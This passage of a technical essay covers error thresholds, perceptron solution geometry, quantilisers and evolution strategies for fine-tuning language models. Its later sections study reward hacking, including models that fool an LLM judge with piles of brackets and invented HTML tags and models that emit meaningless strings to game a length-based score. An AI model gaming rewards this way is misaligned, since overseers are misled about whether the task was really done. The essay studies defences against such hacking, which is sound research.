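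Bull and colleagues stress that crossing the threshold differs from extinction. In the example, the population survives as the sturdier type until μ₂ reaches 0.5, when even that type no longer replaces itself. Their simplest model also assumes that no mutant turns back into genotype 1. If a few do, genotype 1 never quite disappears, but the result is otherwise almost the same.

Claus Wilke and colleagues tested the prediction on self-copying computer programs in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). They bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other but otherwise under identical conditions. They then made fast copiers that had evolved at the low rate compete with slower ones that had evolved at the high rate. The slower copiers always won once the mutation rate was high enough, according to *Validating viral quasispecies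 with digital organisms*. Wilke and colleagues called this "survival of the flattest".

Flatness helps only past the threshold. In *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, simulated populations on steep peaks competed with populations on flat ones that replicated about equally fast overall. The steep populations won all but one contest, and the one that lost was already very close to its error threshold. Likewise, a robustness-seeking optimiser that runs well below σ* will keep the better narrow solution, so its smoothing alone is little reason to avoid it.

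### When nearly all solutions are isolated

Each task so far has had one narrow solution and one broad rival that scores lower. Many tasks instead have an enormous number of equally correct solutions, so it matters whether any of them is broad. Mathematicians have studied this question closely for the binary perceptron, a very simple neural network whose n weights are each either +1 or −1.

The network has to satisfy m random conditions. Each condition supplies n random numbers g₁, …, gₙ and requires

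g₁x₁ + … + gₙxₙ ≥ κ√n

where the x's are the weights and κ is a fixed margin. The ratio α = m/n measures how crowded the problem is. With κ = 0, solutions almost certainly exist for large n if α is below about 0.833, and almost certainly don't above it. In the symmetric version of the problem, each sum must lie between −κ√n and κ√n.

A solution is isolated if reaching another solution requires flipping some fixed fraction of all its weights. At every α above zero, nearly all solutions are isolated. Mathematicians proved this first for the symmetric version and later for the standard one. *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2019) compares the landscape to a golf course and treats isolated solutions as the counterpart of narrow minima. Simple algorithms still succeed when α is small enough, although one would expect any search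 to fail on such a landscape.

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that at low α there is also a connected cluster of solutions, in which you can move from one solution to another by flipping one weight at a time. In the symmetric version, the cluster is so wide that two of its members differ in every weight. It contains only an exponentially small share of all solutions, but an algorithm that takes about n² steps finds a member of such a cluster with probability approaching 1 as n grows. For the symmetric version, the algorithm first sets most of the weights arbitrarily. It then goes through the remaining weights in blocks, finds the conditions whose sums are furthest from zero, and sets each new weight by a majority vote of those conditions.

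Abbe and colleagues also proved that almost all solutions meeting a stricter margin than the task requires belong to wide clusters of solutions to the original task. Where a task has slack, a designer can use a slightly stricter margin than necessary as one way to steer towards broad solutions without adding noise.

That left open whether an algorithm might also find isolated solutions. Two papers from 2026 rule this out for two kinds of algorithm. Both assume that the numbers in the conditions are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Their results hold for any fixed κ and any α above zero, in the limit of large n.

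Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, consider algorithms whose output changes little when the input does. To state the condition, mix the input with a small amount of fresh noise:

new input = √(1 − η)·(old input) + √η·(fresh random input)

Here η shrinks towards zero as n grows, but more slowly than (log n)/n. The algorithm is stable if, with the same random seed, its two outputs almost always lie within a distance that is small compared with √n. In the limit, a stable algorithm lands near an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. A second theorem shows that if a stable algorithm almost always finds some solution, the probability that it finds an isolated one tends to zero.

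The 0.842 bound is weak, and Gong and colleagues don't suggest that any algorithm reaches it. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) proves a limit of zero for a different class, online algorithms. An online algorithm receives the random numbers for one weight at a time and must fix that weight permanently before it receives the next. The probability that it outputs an isolated solution tends to zero, even if it uses randomness, stores all earlier inputs and has unlimited computing time. The theorem also covers solutions that are only slightly isolated, with no other solution within a number of flips that grows a little faster than (log n)⁴.

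The proof uses the fact that, near the end of the run, the weights already fixed can lead to at most one isolated solution, so each of the last few weights has exactly one acceptable value. Li and Schoenbach show that an algorithm which chooses these values without seeing the later numbers will almost never get them all right. Unlimited computing time doesn't help, because the algorithm lacks the information it needs.

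Neither theorem covers fast algorithms that read the whole input before deciding and whose output jumps when the input changes slightly. Narrow solutions can also be easy to find when a task has structure that a method can use. For example, division immediately gives 19 as the solution to 17x = 323, although 18 and 20 both fail.

In the perceptron, the typical solution is isolated, but the algorithms that work find the minority of solutions that sit in a broad cluster, even when nobody designed them to smooth. Smoothing loses nothing here, because a solution in the cluster satisfies every condition as well as an isolated one does. The loss is serious only when no correct solution is broad, as with a password or a checksum. The retention curve of one correct solution can't show which case applies, since that solution may be one of the isolated majority. It is better to collect correct solutions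 from several different methods and measure the broadest.

### Quantilisers and rare solutions

Some cautious optimisers lose narrow solutions without perturbing anything. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed one, the quantiliser, to limit the damage from a flawed score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the method. It requires a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, each with its usual probability. The quantiliser ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so q = 0.1 means the best 10%. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

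No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so if harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. This limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

The same limit applies to correct solutions. Suppose they have a total probability p in the base distribution, they rank above everything else, and p is less than q. The quantiliser then picks one of them with probability p/q. For a target with p = 10⁻⁶, which is about 20 bits narrow, the figures are:

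| q | Chance of a correct solution | Limit on expected harm, relative to the base distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 2 | 500,000 times |

If the correct solution has a base probability of one in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 almost always returns a wrong answer from the best 1%. To get the correct solution half the time, the designer must lower q to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which gives up nearly all of the protection against disastrous actions. A disastrous action with the same base probability and an equally high score would then also come up half the time. Changing q scales both probabilities together, so it cannot make the correct solution more likely than the disaster.

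Drawing many times from the cautious quantiliser makes a correct solution easier to find but weakens the limit on harm. At q = 0.01, ten thousand draws include a correct solution 63% of the time, and an evaluator could then pick the best draw. But taking the best of N draws can multiply an action's probability by up to N, on top of the quantiliser's own factor of 100, so the limit on harm rises from 100 times to a million times.

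The chance of drawing a correct solution also depends on what ranks above it. If exploits with a total base probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶ score higher than the correct solutions, they fill the whole top fraction when q = 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the chance of a correct solution falls from one half to zero. At q = 0.01, the chance would still be 1 in 10,000.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) expresses the guarantee in terms of reward. Let k be the most the base distribution can lose on average through effects the proxy reward omits. If those effects can only be harmful, the quantiliser's true performance is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. With k = 0.01, the deduction is 1 when q = 0.01 and 5,000 when q = 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, there is no guarantee for any q below 1, because rare large gains may offset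 equally large losses in the base distribution's average.

Carey also tried quantilisers on three simulated games with deliberately flawed scores. In all three, they achieved more of the true goal than ordinary optimisers, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one, a hopping robot, with q = 0.01. The base distributions came from between 380 and 3,835 recorded games. A solution with a base probability of one in a million would almost certainly be missing from a collection that size, so a quantiliser trained on it would have no example of that solution to select.

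A better base distribution helps more than a smaller q. If examples from experts raise p from one in a million to one in a thousand, a quantiliser with q = 0.002 finds a correct solution half the time, and its harm is limited to 500 times that of the new base distribution. For the same success rate with the old base distribution, the limit would be 500,000 times that distribution's harm. This is an improvement only if the experts' examples are no more harmful than the ones they replace.

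## Adding noise to a model's weights when its answers must be exact

The calculations so far add noise to the solution itself. When a language model writes the solution, an optimiser can instead add noise to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Even when small changes to an answer would make it wrong, many nearby settings of the weights can produce that same answer. In that case, averaging performance over those settings need not make the answer less exact.

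### One exact answer, many sets of weights

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In one of their examples the numbers are 49, 41 and 73, and the target is 17. One correct answer is

49 − (73 − 41)

Replacing any digit or operator makes this answer wrong, so its retention curve under such edits drops to zero at the first edit.

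A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit. Noise in the weights therefore changes the text only when it changes which token has the highest logit. Suppose the correct token's logit is 4 above the next highest, and noise changes that lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The second token overtakes the correct one in about one in 32,000 noisy copies of the model. If an answer has 100 such tokens and the noise affects each independently, 99.7% of the copies write exactly the same text. With a lead of 2, only 10% do. The range of weights that produces an exact answer is therefore wider when the correct tokens have larger leads.

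A noisy copy that writes different text may still be correct. In the Countdown example, the model miscalculates 49 + 41 as 80 and so dismisses a valid solution. It then finds another and gets full marks, because the evaluator checks only the final expression and its format. Smoothing over weights also averages the noisy copies' scores, not their answers, so it doesn't push the model towards an averaged answer such as 17.3.

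### What happened on Countdown

Qiu and colleagues trained seven open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on 200 Countdown problems and tested them on 2,000 others. They ran evolution strategies for 500 steps, with 30 noisy copies of the model per step and a noise scale of σ = 0.001. Earlier work had used 10,000 copies or more, on networks with at most a few million weights.

For comparison, they trained the same models by reinforcement learning, which samples answers from the model and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely without adding noise to the weights. PPO uses a second network to estimate how good an answer will be, while GRPO compares several answers to the same problem. Every method used the same number of scored answers in training. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with GRPO represented by the best of four versions for each model.

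| Model | Before training | PPO | Best GRPO version | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
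| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies did better on every model than the methods that don't use weight noise, which suggests that such noise doesn't rule out exact answers. The size of the lead is less certain, because most of the best GRPO figures come from a software library run at its default settings, and tuning might have improved them. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tuned both methods on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and found a smaller gap. Countdown accuracy rose from 20.5% to 78.6% with evolution strategies and to 74.5% with GRPO.

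### Why so much noise does so little harm

The noise in these experiments is small for each weight but large in total. With d weights, a noisy copy lies about σ√d from the original. Hoy and colleagues used σ = 0.0015 on about 4 billion weights, a distance of about 95. The entire GRPO training run on Countdown moved the weights a distance of only 1.

As with the simulated humanoid's network, most directions must hardly affect the score, and Hoy and colleagues' theory of how the weights move supports this. In a direction that doesn't affect the score, each step of evolution strategies is random, so the weights wander. After T steps with N copies and a step-size setting α, the expected distance from the start is about

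α√(dT/N)

With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and T = 100, the predicted distance is 87, and the measured distance was 87.28. After three more tasks of 100 steps each, the prediction is 173 and the measurement was 173.00. So nearly all the movement was a random walk, yet the first 100 steps raised Countdown accuracy to 75.1%.

The solution is much narrower in the directions that do matter. When Hoy and colleagues moved the original model along the direction GRPO had found, accuracy rose quickly up to the trained solution and fell quickly beyond it, so the width in that direction is roughly 1. But noise that is equal in all directions moves a copy by only about σ = 0.0015 along any one of them. If every important direction had a width of 1, halving the smoothed score would take about 600,000 of them. A solution can therefore be narrow in the directions that determine its answers and still lose almost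 nothing to noise spread over 4 billion directions.

Hoy and colleagues also mixed the weights of the two trained models in different proportions. The mixtures scored about as well as the two models, which suggests that both methods had reached the same broad region.

The random walk can still damage other skills, since a direction that is irrelevant to Countdown may matter elsewhere. After Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose slightly to 78.3% with GRPO. Training for 300 steps per task instead of 100 gave the best accuracy on single tasks, but badly damaged performance on the tasks learned earlier. Retesting the model's other exact skills after training one with evolution strategies would help catch such damage. Using more copies per step might also reduce it,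 since the distance formula implies a shorter random walk.

### Are good weights common near a trained model?

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, argue that large trained models are surrounded by so many good sets of weights that one can find them by guessing. They define the solution density as the probability that random noise ε improves a model's score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

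This is a hit rate for draws around the trained weights θ. At σ = 0.001, it rose steadily with model size for every margin tested. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, none of 500 noisy copies of a 0.5-billion-weight model did as well as the original, while 64% of the copies of a 32-billion-weight model did as well or better. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

If noise changed which problems a model got right but left its underlying ability the same, about half the copies would match or beat the original by luck. A share of 64% is therefore good evidence that noise does little harm to a large model, but weaker evidence that it often improves one. Densities for larger margins, such as five percentage points, are harder to explain by luck.

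Gan and Isola turned the idea into a training method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 training problems and keeps the best 50. On a new problem, all 50 copies answer and RandOpt returns the most common answer. RandOpt raised the GSM8K score of a 3-billion-weight model from 79.8% to 87.1%, and mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. But it did much worse with only the best copy, and the main comparison gave PPO and GRPO one answer per problem while RandOpt used 50.

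Gan and Isola also checked what kind of mistakes RandOpt had fixed on GSM8K. It corrected the base model's result on 31.3% of the test questions. On 19.0% of the questions, the base model had found the right number but written it in a form that the strict checker rejected, and on 12.3% it had got the number wrong. More than half of the corrections therefore came from meeting the checker's narrow format requirement, not from better arithmetic.

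In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing any weights. They gave each copy a fixed list of random numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, and added these to the logits whenever the model chose a token. Selection and voting worked as in RandOpt. They also tried an even simpler method, in which one unmodified model answers 50 times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the answers go to a vote without any selection. These are their results for OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion weights:

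| Task | Original model | Noise in weights | Noise in logits | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

In this comparison, the method that adds noise to the weights used 5,000 copies, and the one that adds noise to the logits used 1,000. When both used 5,000, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 comparisons, and each method did better in three of the other six. Selection still matters for weaker models. On Countdown, with a model of 1.5 billion weights, plain voting reached at most 34.3%, while adding noise to the weights and using selection reached 37.4%.

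Voting suits this kind of exact task because correct answers are all the same, while wrong ones vary. If a model finds the right number 40% of the time, that number will usually win the vote, as long as no single wrong number comes up nearly as often. Voting is harder to use on proofs, because two correct proofs of a theorem rarely share their text, which leaves nothing obvious to count.

RandOpt's success is therefore weak evidence that specialists surround a trained model, though Dufour and colleagues say their results don't rule this out. Their criticism doesn't affect the Countdown results from evolution strategies, because those come from single trained models without a vote. It also doesn't affect the finding that matters for smoothing, which is that most noisy copies of a large model still answer about as well as the original.

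### Steps that carry no information

Requiring an exact answer causes a second problem, even when a wide range of weights would produce that answer. If an answer earns 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, two copies of the model with different noise added to their weights often get the same total score, so comparing them doesn't show which direction is better.

Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how often this happens. They use copies in pairs, one with noise ε and the other with −ε, and let both attempt the same B problems. The pair is useless if both copies solve the same number. If q is the probability of such a tie, the probability that all N pairs in a step tie is q^N, assuming that the pairs are independent. For models of moderate accuracy,

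q ≈ 1/√(4πB·p₀(1 − p₀)(1 − ρ))

where p₀ is the model's accuracy before training and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' successes. Ties are common if the batch is small, if the model solves nearly all or nearly none of the problems, or if noise rarely changes which ones it solves.

For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, Cho and Han measured p₀ = 0.466 and ρ = 0.424 with batches of 16 problems. The formula gives

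q ≈ 1/√(4π × 16 × 0.466 × 0.534 × 0.576) ≈ 0.186

and in 200 test pairs the actual share of ties was 0.190. With two pairs per step, 0.190² = 3.6% of steps carry no information. With three pairs it is 0.7%. Signal is plentiful in this case.

Many steps carry no information when the model almost never hits the target. Suppose the model solves one problem in a thousand. The formula then gives an impossible value above 1, but q can be bounded directly. Each pair writes 32 answers, so the chance that any of them is correct is at most 3.2%, and q is at least 0.968. Even with 30 pairs, at least 38% of steps carry no information. If the model solves one problem in a million, the figure is 99.9%. A step in which every copy scores zero gives no direction, whatever the σ or step size, although a different σ may change how often that happens.

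Larger batches help in proportion to their size. The smallest model in Qiu and colleagues' experiment started at 0.1% accuracy. If each of its 30 copies attempted all 200 training problems, about six of the 6,000 answers in a step would be correct. The score also included a small bonus for the right format, so the copies' scores could differ before any of them solved a problem.

Rewarding the probability that the model gives to a known correct answer avoids almost all ties. That probability changes continuously with the weights, so a single pair is enough. But this method requires the correct answer in advance, so it can't be used to find a proof that nobody has.

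Some failures that look like a lack of signal come from rescaling the scores. Many implementations rescale them in each step to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With only two pairs, the rescaled values always have the same size and opposite signs, whether the pairs differed by one problem or by ten. A lucky answer then moves the weights as far as a real improvement does. Cho and Han trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K and on TREC, a question-classification test, using two pairs and 200 steps. Accuracy collapsed in all six cases with rescaling and improved in five of them without it.

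The exception was the weakest model, with 0.5 billion weights, which avoided the collapse on GSM8K but did not improve. Cho and Han attribute this to the model's limited ability. Ties don't explain it, because at the same batch size its q was 0.165, so about 97% of steps contained at least one pair with different scores. Those differences evidently didn't produce useful weight updates, though a run with more pairs might have done better.

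### Where the weights themselves are narrow

Gan and Isola tested 500 noisy copies of this model on this task, and none matched the original. That implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.6% of such copies are as good. The small model seems to sit on a narrow peak, where nearly any random change makes its arithmetic worse. At the top of a peak, adding ε and adding −ε both lower the score, and the difference between the two scores is mostly chance.

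Small models are not always this fragile. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the same 0.5-billion-weight model went from 0.1% to 14.4% on Countdown. Noise could do little harm there because the model solved almost no Countdown problems to begin with, but it already solved about 30% of GSM8K problems, and noise could destroy that ability. The fall in MMLU scores in Hoy and colleagues' experiment may be a similar case. The score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points while the MMLU score fell, possibly because remembering a particular fact depends on weights that following instructions does not. But one model and two tests are too few to establish which skills are fragile.

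Testing noisy copies at the planned σ before training shows whether a model is fragile. If accuracy drops from 60% to 20%, the noise is too large for this model and a smaller σ is worth trying. If the copies are made in pairs, they can also be used to estimate q. With 200 pairs and 16 problems, the test requires 6,400 answers, about as many as a few training steps.

There is less evidence for larger models. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, used evolution strategies on models with up to 32 billion weights and tested them on competition mathematics. They measured how often at least one of k attempts was correct, the relevant measure when a reliable checker can pick out the right one. Evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning on this measure at every model size, and on GSM8K the advantage typically began after two attempts. The largest models now in use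 are much bigger, and none of the experiments described here tested them.

The tasks were also only moderately narrow. With three numbers, two operations and one pair of brackets, there are 192 possible Countdown expressions. For 49, 41 and 73, eight of them equal 17, so one guess in 24 is correct. A guess at a long proof may be billions of times less likely to be correct. Once a model could write such a proof, broad weights would still protect it from the noise, but nearly every training step before then would provide no information.

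## Deciding whether to seek flat optima as a guard against reward hacking

Evolution strategies solved Countdown problems exactly while averaging over noisy weights, so an optimiser can prefer broad regions of weights and still find correct solutions. But this preference guards against reward hacking only if exploits occupy narrower regions than honest solutions. Ackermann and colleagues make the fullest case that exploits are narrower, with a theoretical argument and experiments on language models of 0.5 to 3 billion weights.

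### From flat weights to an accurate proxy reward

The argument has three steps.

1. Penalising steep slopes during training steers a model towards weights around which its average proxy reward changes little.
2. At such weights, the proxy reward also changes little between similar answers that the model is likely to write.
3. If the true reward (the intended goal expressed as a score) changes little between similar answers too, then a large jump in the proxy reward between two of them must be an error. A model that rarely writes such pairs of answers avoids errors of this kind.

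Training therefore maximises

J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J(θ) is the average proxy reward of a model with weights θ. The gradient ∇J lists the slope of J along each weight, ‖∇J‖² is the sum of the squared slopes, and γ sets how much proxy reward the optimiser will give up for a gentler slope. To estimate the effect of the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues calculate the gradient, move the weights a small distance along it, calculate it again and compare the two. This is cheap. In one set of runs it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds.

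The link between jumps and errors has a formula. A standard model of preferences assumes that people prefer an answer whose true reward is higher by z with probability

B(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between answers. Two answers within a distance δ then differ in true reward by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two of the model's answers to the same prompt lie within δ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. The proxy's error in predicting preferences then exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

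2·(B(K) − B(Lδ))²·P

For example, if two summaries say almost the same thing, their true rewards might differ by at most 0.5, and people would prefer the better one at most 62% of the time. If their proxy rewards differ by more than 3, the proxy predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one over 95% of the time. The bound is then 0.22P.

This is only a lower bound on the error. Reducing P removes one source of error, but the proxy can still be wrong in other ways. The proof that flat weights give flat rewards over answers assumes that answers vary continuously, with bell-curve noise around an average. Language models instead choose from a fixed list of tokens, so the case for using the method on them rests mostly on experiments.

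### What the penalty did in experiments

In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human preferences, labelling the training comparisons and judging the final summaries. A smaller reward model, trained on those labels, supplied the proxy reward, so they could see when the proxy went wrong.

Ackermann and colleagues used no explicit gradient penalty in their main comparison. The usual guard is a KL penalty, which penalises a model for moving its answer probabilities away from those of the original model. They periodically replaced the original with the current model as the point of comparison, and kept training after the reward had levelled off, when gradients tend to shrink. With these "reference resets", a model with 1 billion weights beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, against 62.2% with an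 ordinary KL penalty. Of three other models, two gained 8 and 16 percentage points and one lost half a point. Weakening the KL penalty didn't reproduce the gain, although in theory it should lead to the same final model as the resets.

After the reward levelled off in each cycle, the gradient, the sharpness and the proxy's prediction error all fell. Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest loss of reward among 32 noisy copies of the model. All three might fall simply because training settles down, so this is only a correlation. Directly varying γ, the strength of the gradient penalty, gave better evidence. A stronger penalty produced a lower prediction error, in some runs lower than before training began, which neither resets nor a KL penalty achieved.

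The explicit gradient penalty also did well on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the results, so an answer that exploited its biases would count as a success. The trained 3-billion-weight model beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. For the smaller models, the gradient penalty's lead over the KL penalty was under two percentage points in the main comparison. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-weight model with new reward models, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty every time, but resets did best with the most accurate reward model.

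GSM8K's school arithmetic problems are a better test for narrow targets, because a numerical answer is either right or wrong. Some models were trained with a rule that checked the number, and others with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as judge, which saw the correct answer and scored responses from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

| Guard | Exact check, 0.5 billion weights | Exact check, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
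|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a guard, models trained against the judge learned to fool it with piles of brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. The 1.5-billion-weight model had solved 37.5% of the problems before training, and it lost almost all of that measured ability during this training.

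The gradient penalty's lead over the KL penalty may be partly due to tuning. Ackermann and colleagues reused the strengths of both penalties from earlier experiments, and report trying a higher learning rate only for the gradient penalty and for training without a guard. But the gradient penalty's improvement over no guard is too large for tuning to explain. Training with the exact check and no guard gave higher accuracy than training with the judge and the gradient penalty.

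The gradient penalty did not reduce accuracy on these tasks with exact answers. In the runs with an exact check, a wrong but perfectly formatted whole number could earn 3 of the 5 available points. The penalty made formatting slightly worse there and arithmetic better. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Training without it improved accuracy on the easiest questions at the expense of harder ones, which Ackermann and colleagues call a form of reward hacking. That stretches the term, since the model still had to answer the easy questions correctly.

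*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) gives further evidence that seeking flat optima need not harm performance on tasks that require exact answers. The method periodically moves the weights a short distance in the direction that hurts the score most, calculates an update there, and applies it to the original weights. On mathematics with an exact checker, it maintained single-attempt accuracy and raised the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was correct. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary GRPO can keep widening the gap in probability between a common correct solution and a rare one. They prove that, under certain conditions, seeking flatness slows this widening, which is useful when only a rare line of reasoning solves a hard problem. Because the checker was exact, though, the experiment doesn't test whether flatness prevents reward hacking.

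### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on a score that was easy to exploit. They trained a 7-billion-weight model to give short answers, using

score = −|length of answer − length of reference answer|

The score did not depend on whether the answer was right. Qiu and colleagues trained four models for each setting on only two prompts, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other asking whether penguins can fly. They used eight prompts for testing.

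GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when it had no KL penalty or a very weak one (0.01), but not when the penalty was 0.0167 or higher. Qiu and colleagues saw no such strings from evolution strategies at any of three noise scales, even without a KL penalty. The best average scores were similar, at 0.919 for evolution strategies and 0.911 for GRPO without hacking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since 0 means an answer 2,000 characters too long or too short, both averages still correspond to errors of more than 160 characters.

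Only the difference in hacking was measured, and the sample is small. The 12 runs with evolution strategies showed no hacking, but if they were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, describes "a couple of examples" of hacking by evolution strategies in this experiment, whereas the February 2026 version of the paper reports none.

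Qiu and colleagues' explanation is a conjecture that the neighbours of a hacked solution usually score poorly, so a method that averages over neighbours will avoid such solutions. The idea builds on Lehman and colleagues' finding that evolution strategies favour robust networks. Qiu and colleagues also hope that averaging smooths out a jagged reward landscape, but add that "direct evidence for this hypothesis still needs to be obtained".

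The scoring rule gives a reason to doubt that flatness kept evolution strategies away from the exploits. The reference answer to "What is the capital of France?" is "Paris", so any five-character string gets full marks. With 95 printable characters, there are 7.7 billion such strings. Replacing a letter of "Paris" makes the answer wrong but leaves the score unchanged, so the exploits form a plateau under character substitutions, and the correct answer is one point on it. If flatness did keep evolution strategies away from the exploits, it must have been flatness with respect to the weights, and Qiu and colleagues did not measure the scores around a hacked model's weights.

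They also mention a cause unrelated to flatness. GRPO samples each token at random, so it can produce a meaningless symbol by chance, and if that symbol receives a high score, training makes it more likely. Their evolution strategies use greedy decoding, so a symbol appears only if the noise makes it the most probable token. This difference alone could explain the result. Training with evolution strategies at a much smaller noise scale would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove most of the smoothing but keep the same way of exploring.

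Evolution strategies also changed the model's answer probabilities less than GRPO did in this experiment, but they do not always do so. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on several tasks in turn, training on mathematics changed its answers to chemistry questions by a KL divergence of 0.62 with evolution strategies and 0.01 with GRPO.

### When similar answers have different true rewards

The theory's third step doesn't help with the sorting function, because the correct program and its near miss differ by one character but have true rewards of 1 and 0. If one character counts as a distance of 1, L must be at least 1. The formula then requires the proxy reward to jump by more than 1, which cannot happen when all scores lie between 0 and 1. The theory is still valid, but we can't conclude anything about this task from it.

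Assuming a smaller L makes matters worse. Suppose the proxy is a perfect test suite that scores the two programs 1 and 0. Its excess error is zero, but with L = 0.1 and K = 0.9 the formula gives at least 0.069P, because it counts the difference between a program that sorts and one that doesn't as error.

Ackermann and colleagues respond by measuring distance in meaning, for instance with the model's own internal representation of an answer. This seems reasonable for summaries but much less convincing for long proofs, because a version with one false step has nearly the same meaning by most measures but is invalid. A distance that reliably separated valid proofs from invalid ones would already amount to a proof checker, which the designer could use as the evaluator.

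The paper on the gradient penalty acknowledges that reasoning tasks pose a difficulty for its theory, since one could argue that only a single answer in a specific format should earn any reward. The penalty doesn't use a distance between answers, however, so it can still work where the theory doesn't apply, and the GSM8K results suggest that it does.

The other limitation they state is more serious for anyone relying on the guard. If the proxy reward has a flat but incorrect maximum, the penalty may favour it and could even cause reward hacking. They did not see this in their experiments and know of no proxy reward with such a maximum. The sorting tests that accept an empty list come close to being one, at least under edits to the comparison sign.

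A small calculation shows how a model's weights can reach such a maximum. Suppose a single weight w controls how often the model gives an answer that earns 1, with probability p = B(w), and every other answer earns 0. The slope of the average reward is

dJ/dw = p(1 − p)

If p is the probability of the rewarded answer, p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. The formula is the same whether the rewarded answer is honest or an exploit, so a model that hacks on every attempt can be at as flat an optimum as a model that is always right.

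The gradient may grow during hacking because the model's behaviour is changing rapidly, not because of how flat or sharp the solution it reaches is. In the summarisation runs, the gradient also spiked after each reset, while the reward was rising quickly. A sudden increase is a good reason to read some of the model's answers, but they are still worth reading when the gradient is small, because a model that has finished learning an exploit can also have a small gradient.

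### Are exploits sharper than honest solutions?

A commenter on the LessWrong post accepted that noise favours wider regions but doubted that this would reduce hacking in general. The commenter argued that what counts as hacking depends on what the designer wanted, which neither the model nor the score represents. It would therefore be surprising if something as simple as sensitivity to weight changes could separate hacking from honest work.

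This objection seems right in general, but some kinds of exploit could still be sharp. Fooling a small judge with brackets may depend on an odd combination of symbols, whereas there may be many easy ways to learn to stop a program early.

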